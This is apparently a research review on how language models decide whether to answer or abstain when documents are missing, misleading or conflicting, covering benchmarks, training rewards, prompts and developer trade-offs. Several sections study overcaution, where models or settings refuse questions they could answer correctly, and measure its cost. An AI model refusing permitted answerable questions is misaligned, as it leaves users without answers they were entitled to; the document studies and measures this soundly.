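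*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured the effect with SUM, a set of mathematics problems deliberately made unanswerable. Standard reinforcement fine-tuning could reduce a model's refusal rate by more than 80%. When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, the models recovered much of their ability to refuse and lost little accuracy on solvable problems. The improvement carried over to other kinds of mathematics and to factual questions.

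This is the strongest evidence for the reward explanation, because the remedy changed what the training rewarded but kept the reasoning. If long reasoning made models unable to abstain, a modest number of unanswerable problems would be unlikely to restore that ability.

AbstentionBench gives the explanation weaker support. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 models before and after a stage of reinforcement learning with checkable answers. They report that this stage harmed abstention, but average recall fell only from 53% to 51% in the 8B model and from 67% to 66% in the 70B model. Those losses are much smaller than the drops of 20 and 28 points. Rewards also could have affected DeepSeek R1 Distill only indirectly, because it learned to reason by imitating the larger R1's replies.

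Ravikumar argues that rewarding answers teaches models a general habit of committing, which spreads to other tasks. The main evidence is an experiment by Yin and colleagues (2026) on models that can call outside tools, such as a search engine. Training on school mathematics, with no tools involved, made models more likely to call tools they didn't have. But the same problem appeared when a prompt switched reasoning on without any new training, so rewards can't be the whole explanation in that case.

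Ravikumar also draws on a proof by Bastounis and colleagues (2024) that a system that gives consistent answers to every paraphrase of a question must hallucinate infinitely often on some kinds of problem if it always answers. Ravikumar doesn't claim that current models are consistent enough for the proof to apply, so the proof can't explain why one model abstains less than another.

### Doubt that doesn't reach the answer

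Reasoning models often answer a question even after identifying a problem with it. One AbstentionBench question asks how fast the top of a sliding ladder is moving when it is 3 metres above the ground. The researchers had removed the preceding text, including the information needed to solve the problem. The model s1.1 wrote several times in its reasoning that the ladder's length was missing. It then tried lengths of 5 and 6 metres, worked backwards from the four answer options, and chose 6√2 metres per second.

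When Kirichenko and colleagues gave their judge the reasoning as well as the final answer, it found more expressions of uncertainty, but it also flagged more questions that the model was right to answer. Doubt in a chain of reasoning is therefore an imperfect signal, since some models, including s1.1, express doubt even when they are on the right track.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied this mismatch in five small reasoning models, using 1,000 problems from SUM. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem couldn't be solved. The models failed in two ways. Some invented the missing information and gave an answer, while others kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

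The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. The model could abstain correctly in more than half of the cases where it had run out of tokens, but less often in those where it had invented information.

The researchers also asked the models at these points to explain why the question was unanswerable, and many explanations were correct. But the request told the models that the question was unanswerable, so they might have found the flaw only because of that.

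The models' internal activity, the numbers they compute as they process text, provides better evidence. Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from these numbers whether a question was answerable. For most of the models, its accuracy rose above 80% by the end of the reasoning. The numbers therefore contained information about the flaw even without a leading question, although the classifier may partly have detected doubts that the model had already written down.

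"Err knowingly" still overstates what happened. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning, the models were less confident in "I don't know" on the questions they later failed than on those they correctly declined. In many failures, the model probably had some confidence in "I don't know", but too little to keep it from giving an answer.

### Answering a different question

Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, propose that when a model answers but should have abstained, it has often replaced the user's question with a different one. In the ladder example, s1.1 could have solved a problem about a 5-metre ladder sliding at a known speed, but the user hadn't asked that question.

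They turn this idea into a test called trace inversion:

1. The model answers the question and writes out its reasoning.
2. A language model sees only the reasoning and reconstructs the question it seems to address.
3. Three automatic methods compare the reconstructed question with the original, and the system abstains if a majority find them too different.

Gourabathina and colleagues ran the test with four models on nine datasets. They counted a decision as right if the system abstained when the model's answer would be wrong and answered otherwise. Trace inversion beat five existing methods in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-OSS 120B, a reasoning model, trace inversion made the right decision 76.2% of the time on average, compared with 64.8% for the best alternative.

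The method's success doesn't show why reasoning models abstain less than conventional ones, because it also worked on a conventional model. It raised the average for Qwen2.5 32B, prompted to write out its steps, by the same 11.4 points, from 62.4% to 73.8%. Misreading the question may therefore be a common cause of wrong answers in both kinds of model.

The idea may explain o3's results with a single unreliable document. When asked for the agency's budget, o3 may in effect have answered "What budget does this document give?" The correct answer to that question is $9.5 billion, however unreliable the source. Nobody appears to have applied trace inversion to the SMeL documents, and outsiders can't easily check this explanation because OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning.

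### Reasoning models that abstain more

Several reasoning models don't fit the pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained more than any other model on the SMeL task with one document. On AbstentionBench, o1 had a recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%, and o1 was more accurate on answerable questions.

Newer models can also do much better than older ones. The results below are from Liu and colleagues, who tested the models without any added intervention. UMWP is a set of math word problems, some of them unanswerable.

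| Model | Abstained on unanswerable SUM problems | Abstained on unanswerable UMWP problems | Accuracy on answerable UMWP problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 16.9% | 30.7% | 77.7% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 21.1% | 47.7% | 90.3% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 37.0% | 49.7% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.2% | 80.0% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 54.2% | 82.3% | 94.3% |

Of the two 14B models, Qwen3 abstained 17 points more often on SUM and 33 points more often on UMWP. It was still slightly more accurate on the answerable UMWP problems, but about 4 points less accurate on the answerable SUM problems.

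All five models are reasoning models, so this comparison can't show that reasoning helped Qwen3 abstain, but it does show that reasoning models need not have low abstention rates. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-mini also abstained more than the earlier o4-mini. Ravikumar attributes the improvement in released models to later training for honesty, but gives no measurements of its effect.

Even in the best result in the table, the model correctly abstained on just over half of the unanswerable SUM problems, although the prompt explicitly offered "I don't know" as an answer.

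### Choosing an answer and declining to give one

The OpenAI models that rarely chose the wrong document when given two also had a weakness: they almost never declined to answer when given only a bad one. This may be because reasoning helps a model choose when the evidence favours one answer, but doesn't by itself make it decline when the evidence favours none.

In SMeL, o3's failure rate went from about 6% on one task to nearly 100% on the other. The models, instructions and document style were the same in both tasks, so they can't explain the difference. AbstentionBench shows a similar split, with both reasoning models gaining accuracy but losing recall. In RefusalBench, giving Claude 4 Sonnet room to reason barely improved its refusals.

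A model could produce these results without two separate abilities, by always giving whichever answer has the most support. Better reasoning would then help it compare a story with an encyclopedia, but would never lead it to abstain, because even a poor source gives its answer more support than any other answer has. This rule is also the best policy when scoring doesn't penalize errors.

Gemini's results are the main evidence against the stronger claim that reasoning prevents models from declining to answer. Gemini chose well between two documents, yet still declined about half of the questions that came with only an unreliable document. In the training experiment by Shi and colleagues, models also learned to refuse while continuing to reason. Neither result shows that reasoning caused the abstentions. To test that, researchers would need to run the same model with reasoning on and off, using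 only unreliable documents.

The SMeL task also doesn't quite test what a model does when nothing favours an answer. A fan-fiction story is weak evidence for $9.5 billion, but the prompt contains no evidence for any other figure. Even if a model gave the story only a 10% chance of being right, $9.5 billion could still be its best answer. The task therefore measures how much evidence a model needs before it answers. Two equally weak documents that disagree would be a different test, because the evidence wouldn't favour either figure.

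### Conflicts that nothing can settle

There is little data on how reasoning models handle such conflicts. Schuster and colleagues' results with conflicting tables are the clearest, but they cover only conventional models.

RefusalBench includes a reasoning model, o4-mini, but its missed refusal rate for that model combines contradictions with five other kinds of defect. The rate on contradictions alone could be much higher or lower.

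*When Specifications Conflict* (2026) tests the newer models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5-nano on conflicts between two specifications of how the model should behave, such as a description in ordinary language and a set of examples. In one experiment, the models could answer "uncertain" instead of following either specification. GPT-5-nano's abstention rate varied sharply with the kinds of specification in conflict, while DeepSeek's varied less. Choosing which specification to follow is different from judging which fact is true, so these rates may not carry over to conflicting documents. But they suggest that a single abstention rate per model could hide large differences between kinds of conflict.

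The SMeL documents could fill part of this gap with little new work. Ahdritz and Kleiman already have versions of each invented fact in the style of 4chan, fan fiction and an unknown source, along with copies with a slightly different number. Pairing two unreliable documents that disagree would give a model two figures and no good reason to trust either.

If o3 just gives the best-supported answer, it should keep answering and use whichever source it treats as less unreliable. Gemini's results would be more informative. It declined 63% of the questions when its only source was 4chan and 29% when it was fan fiction. If it declined far more than 63% when given both sources and they disagreed, the contradiction would be making it decline more often. If its rate stayed near 29%, it would probably be treating fan fiction as the better source and ignoring the contradiction.

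## Changing how often a system abstains

Developers can make a system abstain more often by changing its prompt, checking its answers before releasing them, or training the model. Each method prevents some errors but also withholds some answers that would have been right. To choose a setting, a developer needs to know how many errors it prevents and how many right answers it withholds.

### Permission to abstain

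The cheapest change is a sentence in the prompt. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this on three small conventional models from 2024 and 2025: Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The benchmark, GRAB-RAG, has 1,000 questions from two public datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each question comes with five passages, in up to four versions:

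- In the supportive version, every passage contains evidence for the answer.
- In the degraded version, two of the five are replaced by passages without the answer.
- In the missing version, none of the passages contains the answer.
- In the misleading version, one passage supports a wrong answer and the other four contain no answer.

Setiawan made the misleading passages by swapping a name, date or number. In one, Jaime Jarrín takes office as president of India instead of Ram Nath Kovind. The swap worked for 532 of the questions.

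One prompt told the models to abstain if the context didn't contain enough information. When the evidence was missing, they answered at most 1% of these 532 questions (Setiawan's introduction says at most 3%). When a fluent passage supported a wrong answer, they answered 13.6% to 74.3%, depending on the model and dataset. Of those answers, 63% repeated the passage's wrong answer and 3% were correct.

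The instruction makes a model check whether the passages contain an answer, and a misleading passage contains one. Every prompt also required the models to answer "using ONLY the provided context", so a model that repeated the planted name was following its instructions. No other passage contradicted the false one, so GRAB-RAG tests how models handle a single bad source, not a conflict between documents.

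The table compares the permission prompt with a prompt that doesn't mention abstaining and with three stronger methods. Results are averaged over the models and datasets. The last column covers questions that the model answered correctly under the permission prompt, so that prompt scores zero there by definition.

| Method | Answered, misleading passage | Answered, supportive passages | Answerable questions withheld, supportive passages |
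|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Permission to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% |
| Permission, with reasoning first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Compare the answer with memory | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Check the passages against memory | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

With supportive passages, permission to abstain changed 378 of 3,000 replies from answers to abstentions. Of the withheld answers, 173 were right and 205 didn't exactly match the answer key. On these questions, the instruction is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 0.84 times as much harm as a right answer does good. But most of the 205 were near misses, and only 71 had no word in common with the correct answer. If the near misses count as right, the threshold rises to about 4.3 times.

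Asking the models to reason step by step about whether the context was sufficient added little. The small average improvement on misleading passages came entirely from Phi-4-mini, which also declined to answer 10% to 16% of the questions it could answer from supportive passages. Llama and Qwen hardly changed, except that Llama answered slightly more HotpotQA questions when the passages were misleading.

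### Comparing the documents with the model's memory

The last two methods in the table prompt the model with each question a second time, without any passages. If the model abstains this time or reports low confidence, the system keeps the answer based on the passages. Otherwise, the first of these methods compares the two answers and abstains if they differ. The second uses a separate model to look for passages that contradict the answer from memory, and abstains if it finds one.

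Both methods made the system answer far fewer misleading questions, but also withhold many correct answers. A system retrieves documents largely because the model's memory is incomplete or wrong, yet these checks make it abstain whenever a good document corrects that memory.

Setiawan confirmed that memory was the main problem by giving the second check the correct answer instead of the remembered one. For Llama on Natural Questions, the share of answerable questions left unanswered when the passages were supportive fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while protection against misleading passages stayed about the same. A real system doesn't have the correct answer, but it could compare the passages with a second, independent search. Setiawan leaves that comparison to future work and presents both memory checks as diagnostic tools, not methods to deploy.

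### A score for conflicting evidence

Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, studied documents that really do contradict each other. They used 920 yes/no health questions, each with one web page that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. They tested six open-weight models with between 4 and 14 billion parameters, including Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, and turned reasoning off where it was on by default. The average accuracy under the five conditions was:

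| Documents supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Correct only | 91.6% |
| Incorrect only | 42.5% |
| Correct, then incorrect | 82.5% |
| Incorrect, then correct | 71.4% |

Reversing the order of the two documents changed 18.6% of the answers on average. Qwen3 8B, when asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, gave "yes" a probability of almost 100% when the correct page came first and almost 0% when it came second. A system that abstained only when the model was unsure would have answered both times.

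Han and colleagues therefore combine the model's confidence with an estimate of the risk that it is confidently wrong. They calculate the score as follows:

1. The model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" give its confidence *c*, which is the larger of the two.
2. A simple classifier estimates *r*, the probability that the answer is wrong despite a confidence above 0.7. Its inputs are the model's uncertainty and numerical summaries of the question and documents.
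3. The conflict-aware score is 0.5*c* − 0.5*r*.
4. The system answers if the score reaches a threshold, which the researchers set on the training questions to answer about 75%, 50% or 25% of them.

For example, an answer with a confidence of 0.95 and a risk of 0.60 scores 0.175, while one with a confidence of 0.80 and a risk of 0.10 scores 0.35. The system would therefore release the less confident answer first.

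When the incorrect document came first, the new score raised accuracy among answered questions by 3.6, 10.4 and 14.4 percentage points over raw confidence at the three targets. With only the incorrect document, the gains were 7.2, 20.4 and 33.4 points. The averages at the strictest target are hard to interpret because some models answered very different shares of the questions under the two scores. But for the four models whose shares nearly matched, the gain was still about 13 points when the incorrect document came first.

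The next table gives the results for that order as counts per 1,000 questions, averaged over the six models and rounded. The rows for the two scores use only the 20% of questions that the researchers held out for testing, while the other rows use all 920. Han and colleagues didn't test the method in the sixth row, but its result follows from the accuracy and flip rates they reported.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
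|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 714 | 286 | 0 |
| Confidence alone, 75% target | 578 | 183 | 239 |
| Conflict-aware score, 75% target | 601 | 155 | 244 |
| Conflict-aware score, 50% target | 431 | 58 | 511 |
| Conflict-aware score, 25% target | 235 | 15 | 750 |
| Abstain if reversing the documents changes the answer | 677 | 138 | 186 |
| Ignore both documents | 824 | 176 | 0 |

Each stricter target prevents fewer errors for each correct answer lost. Moving from answering everything to the 75% target prevents 131 errors and loses 113 correct answers, so it is worthwhile if preventing an error is worth more than 0.86 correct answers. For the step from 75% to 50%, preventing an error must be worth more than about 1.75 correct answers, and for the step from 50% to 25%, more than about 4.6.

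At the 75% target, the simple reversal check gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the conflict-aware score. It needs no training data, but it runs the model twice and can't help when there is only one document. Ignoring the documents did better still, unless wrong answers are penalized heavily. Ignoring them works for well-known health questions, but it would fail for questions about the invented agency's budget or recent news.

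The conflict-aware score would also be harder to use in practice than in these experiments. Han and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each condition, but a developer can't know in advance whether the incorrect document will come first or whether a search will return a correct one at all. The developer would need labelled examples that resemble the system's real mix of searches, and would have to test whether a single classifier works across them.

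### Routing by the amount of disagreement

*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) measures disagreement between the passages directly and uses it to choose among three kinds of reply. A small model, Llama 3 8B, scores how strongly each passage supports each candidate answer. The system converts these scores into shares of belief, counts the remainder as ignorance, and then combines the results across passages.

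Suppose the encyclopedia supports a budget of $11 billion with a belief of 0.8 and an ignorance of 0.2, and the fan-fiction story supports $9.5 billion equally strongly. The conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the shared ignorance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. By default, the system adds 60% of the conflict to the ignorance:

uncertainty = 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.424

The system gives the best-supported answer below 0.35, reports the disagreement from 0.35 up to 0.65, and abstains at 0.65 or above. Here it would report both budgets, although a careful reader would choose the encyclopedia's. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the method treats all passages as equally reliable.

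With this formula, the result also depends on the order in which the system combines the passages. Suppose a third passage supports $11 billion as strongly as the encyclopedia does. If the story comes last, the uncertainty is 0.47 and the system reports a disagreement, but if the story comes second, the uncertainty is 0.22 and the system answers $11 billion.

Hossain and colleagues compared the method with three other retrieval systems, all using Llama 3 70B to write the replies. The results below are for questions with ambiguous or contradictory evidence. A reply counts as a hallucination if it makes at least one factual claim that the evidence or answer key contradicts or doesn't support. The last column assumes that no reply was both a hallucination and an abstention.

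| System | Hallucinated | Abstained | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 68.4% | 5.2% | 26.4% |
| Self-RAG | 52.1% | 18.4% | 29.5% |
| Corrective RAG | 45.3% | 25.1% | 29.6% |
| EvidentialRAG | 34.8% | 39.2% | 26.0% |

The share of replies that were neither hallucinations nor abstentions barely changed, so the systems with fewer hallucinations mostly abstained more. Hossain and colleagues argue that EvidentialRAG isn't simply refusing more often, since its factuality score was also higher, at 47.1 versus 38.5 for Corrective RAG. EvidentialRAG reported the disagreement in 51.2% of the conflicts, compared with 35.2% for Corrective RAG. The researchers count declining to answer because the sources disagree as abstaining, so some of the abstentions may have been useful reports of the disagreement.

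On ordinary multi-step questions, EvidentialRAG abstained 5.2% of the time and was 53.8% accurate, while Corrective RAG abstained 12.5% of the time and was 54.5% accurate. This suggests that EvidentialRAG does little harm to performance when the evidence agrees.

The paper is a poor guide to setting the thresholds, however. The researchers describe a trade-off between safety and usefulness, but their results contradict this. The hallucination rate rose from 32.1% at the setting with the fewest abstentions (28.4%) to 38.2% at the setting with the most (48.5%). Developers should measure the thresholds' effect on their own questions.

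### Training on written judgements

Training can teach a model which questions to decline. Mishra and colleagues trained models to judge each document and name the type of conflict before answering or refusing. They used 862 examples, 272 of which required a refusal. The table shows results for two of the four models, each given a 40-word prompt. The first two columns are counts. The last column covers the 487 questions with a single correct answer and gives the share on which the model adopted that answer.

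| Model and training | Correct refusals, of 128 | Unnecessary refusals, of 608 | Correct answer adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no added training | 1 | 2 | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on final replies | 119 | 52 | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on judgements too | 127 | 17 | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no added training | 2 | 1 | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on final replies | 107 | 53 | 61.3% |
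| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on judgements too | 115 | 18 | 68.6% |

Training on replies alone was enough to make the models refuse. The main benefit of adding the written judgements was that the models refused about two thirds fewer questions that they should have answered.

For Llama, the full training added 126 correct refusals and 15 unnecessary ones, with no loss of correct answers. Qwen lost about 7 points, or roughly 35 correct answers. Its 17 extra refusals can explain at most half of that loss, so the rest must have become wrong or noncommittal answers. The study doesn't report wrong answers separately. The training also made replies about 6.6 times as long for Qwen and 8.6 times as long for Llama, which raises the cost of answering each question.

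A longer prompt isn't a reliable substitute for this training. With a 1,965-word prompt that stated the refusal rule, the untrained Qwen model refused 63.3% of the questions it should have refused, but also about 28% of those it should have answered. After training, with the same prompt, it refused 96.1% of the first group and 3.1% of the second. Training therefore made Qwen better at choosing which questions to refuse, as well as changing how often it refused.

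Llama 3.1 8B refused only 23.4% of the questions with insufficient evidence under Mishra and colleagues' long prompt, but nearly all of those with missing evidence in GRAB-RAG. The two studies used different questions, and GRAB-RAG also required every reply to begin with a field that said either "answer" or "abstain". A developer could try such a field before paying for training.

Mishra and colleagues' refusal questions come with too little evidence to answer them, rather than with two equally credible answers. When opinions conflict, they train the model to present both sides. The high refusal rates therefore don't show that these models would abstain when a conflict can't be settled.

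### Rewards for abstaining

Reinforcement learning can also discourage wrong answers if it rewards abstaining more than answering wrongly. TruthRL, a training method from 2025, uses a three-level reward to do this. Such a reward might give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and -1 for a wrong answer.

In the earlier example of eight attempts at a problem, two were right, five were wrong and one was "I don't know". With this reward, the average is (2 − 5)/8 = −0.375. Compared with that average, the attempts score:

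- right answer: 1 + 0.375 = +1.375
- "I don't know": 0 + 0.375 = +0.375
- wrong answer: −1 + 0.375 = −0.625

Training now makes abstaining more likely on this problem. If each wrong answer loses *L* points, abstaining scores above the average when fewer than *L*/(1 + *L*) of the answered attempts are right. When *L* is 1, abstaining does so whenever wrong attempts outnumber right ones. The threshold is the same as in the answering rule, so a developer can set *L* to match how serious an error is.

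This arithmetic gives the method two weaknesses. First, if a model never abstains in its eight attempts, there is no abstention to reward. A model such as o3, which almost never declined in the SMeL Test, might therefore need examples of abstaining first. Second, if most training questions are too hard for the model, abstaining will nearly always score above the average, and the model may learn to decline questions it could answer.

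The choice of training questions also affects how often a model abstains. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao restored much of their models' ability to refuse by making 10% of the training problems unanswerable. But a model trained only on questions with missing evidence may learn just to check whether the documents contain an answer. That check failed in GRAB-RAG, so a model probably needs training on contradictory documents to learn to abstain when documents conflict.

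The average reward also doesn't show how a model improved, because the total rises by 10 points whether ten abstentions become right answers or ten wrong answers become abstentions.

### Choosing a setting for two users

Suppose a developer tests two settings of the same system on 1,000 questions, of which 100 have conflicting documents. These numbers are invented:

| Setting and questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
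|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive, 100 with conflicts | 65 | 30 | 5 |
| Permissive, 900 ordinary | 840 | 40 | 20 |
| Cautious, 100 with conflicts | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Cautious, 900 ordinary | 800 | 30 | 70 |

Overall, the cautious setting produces 30 fewer errors and 55 fewer right answers. It is the better choice if avoiding one error is worth more than 55/30, or about 1.8, right answers.

One user is a casual reader, for whom an error cancels out one right answer. The other is an editor who prints the answers, and for whom an error cancels out three. The scores below subtract the cost of the errors from the number of right answers:

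| Setting | Reader, error costs 1 | Editor, error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 835 | 695 |
| Cautious | 810 | 730 |
| Cautious for conflicts, permissive otherwise | **840** | **740** |

If they have to use one setting for every question, the reader should choose the permissive one and the editor should choose the cautious one. But both would do better with a system that is cautious only when the documents conflict. Caution is worthwhile for both users on those questions, because it prevents 20 errors and loses 15 right answers. It isn't worthwhile for either user on ordinary questions, where it prevents only 10 errors and loses 40 right answers.

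The combined setting needs a conflict detector, which won't be perfect. If the detector found every conflict but also flagged a random tenth of the ordinary questions, the scores would fall to 837 and 739, still higher than those of either single setting.

### Detecting over-abstention on ordinary questions

A developer who tested only the 100 conflicts would choose the cautious setting for both users and never see what it costs the reader. Total errors would also look reassuring, since they fall from 70 to 40. To find the problem, the developer has to look at the 900 ordinary questions separately:

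1. Choose questions with known answers, whose documents contain the answer and agree on it.
2. Run both settings on the same questions.
3. Find the questions that the permissive setting answers and the cautious setting declines.
4. Grade the permissive setting's answers to them.

If the settings otherwise give the same replies, there are 50 such questions, and the permissive setting gets 40 right and 10 wrong. This means 20% of the answers the cautious setting withholds would have been wrong. Extra abstentions are worthwhile only if that share exceeds 1/(1 + *L*), which is 50% for the reader and 25% for the editor, so the cautious setting abstains too often for both.

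It still chooses which questions to abstain on better than chance, because only 4.5% of all the answers the permissive setting gave to ordinary questions were wrong. A setting can be good at finding answers that are likely to be wrong and still withhold too many.

With only 50 withheld answers, the true share of errors could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. That whole range is clearly too low for the reader, but it is too wide to settle the question for the editor. Grading 300 withheld answers would reduce the margin of error to about 4.5 points, just enough to tell 20% from 25%. Collecting that many would take about 5,400 ordinary questions at the same abstention rates.

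After release, the developer won't know the correct answers in advance. They can still use the permissive setting to rerun a random sample of the questions the system declined, and have a person check the answers against the documents. Sorting that sample by whether the documents conflict would show whether the system is declining the kind of question the developer made it cautious about.
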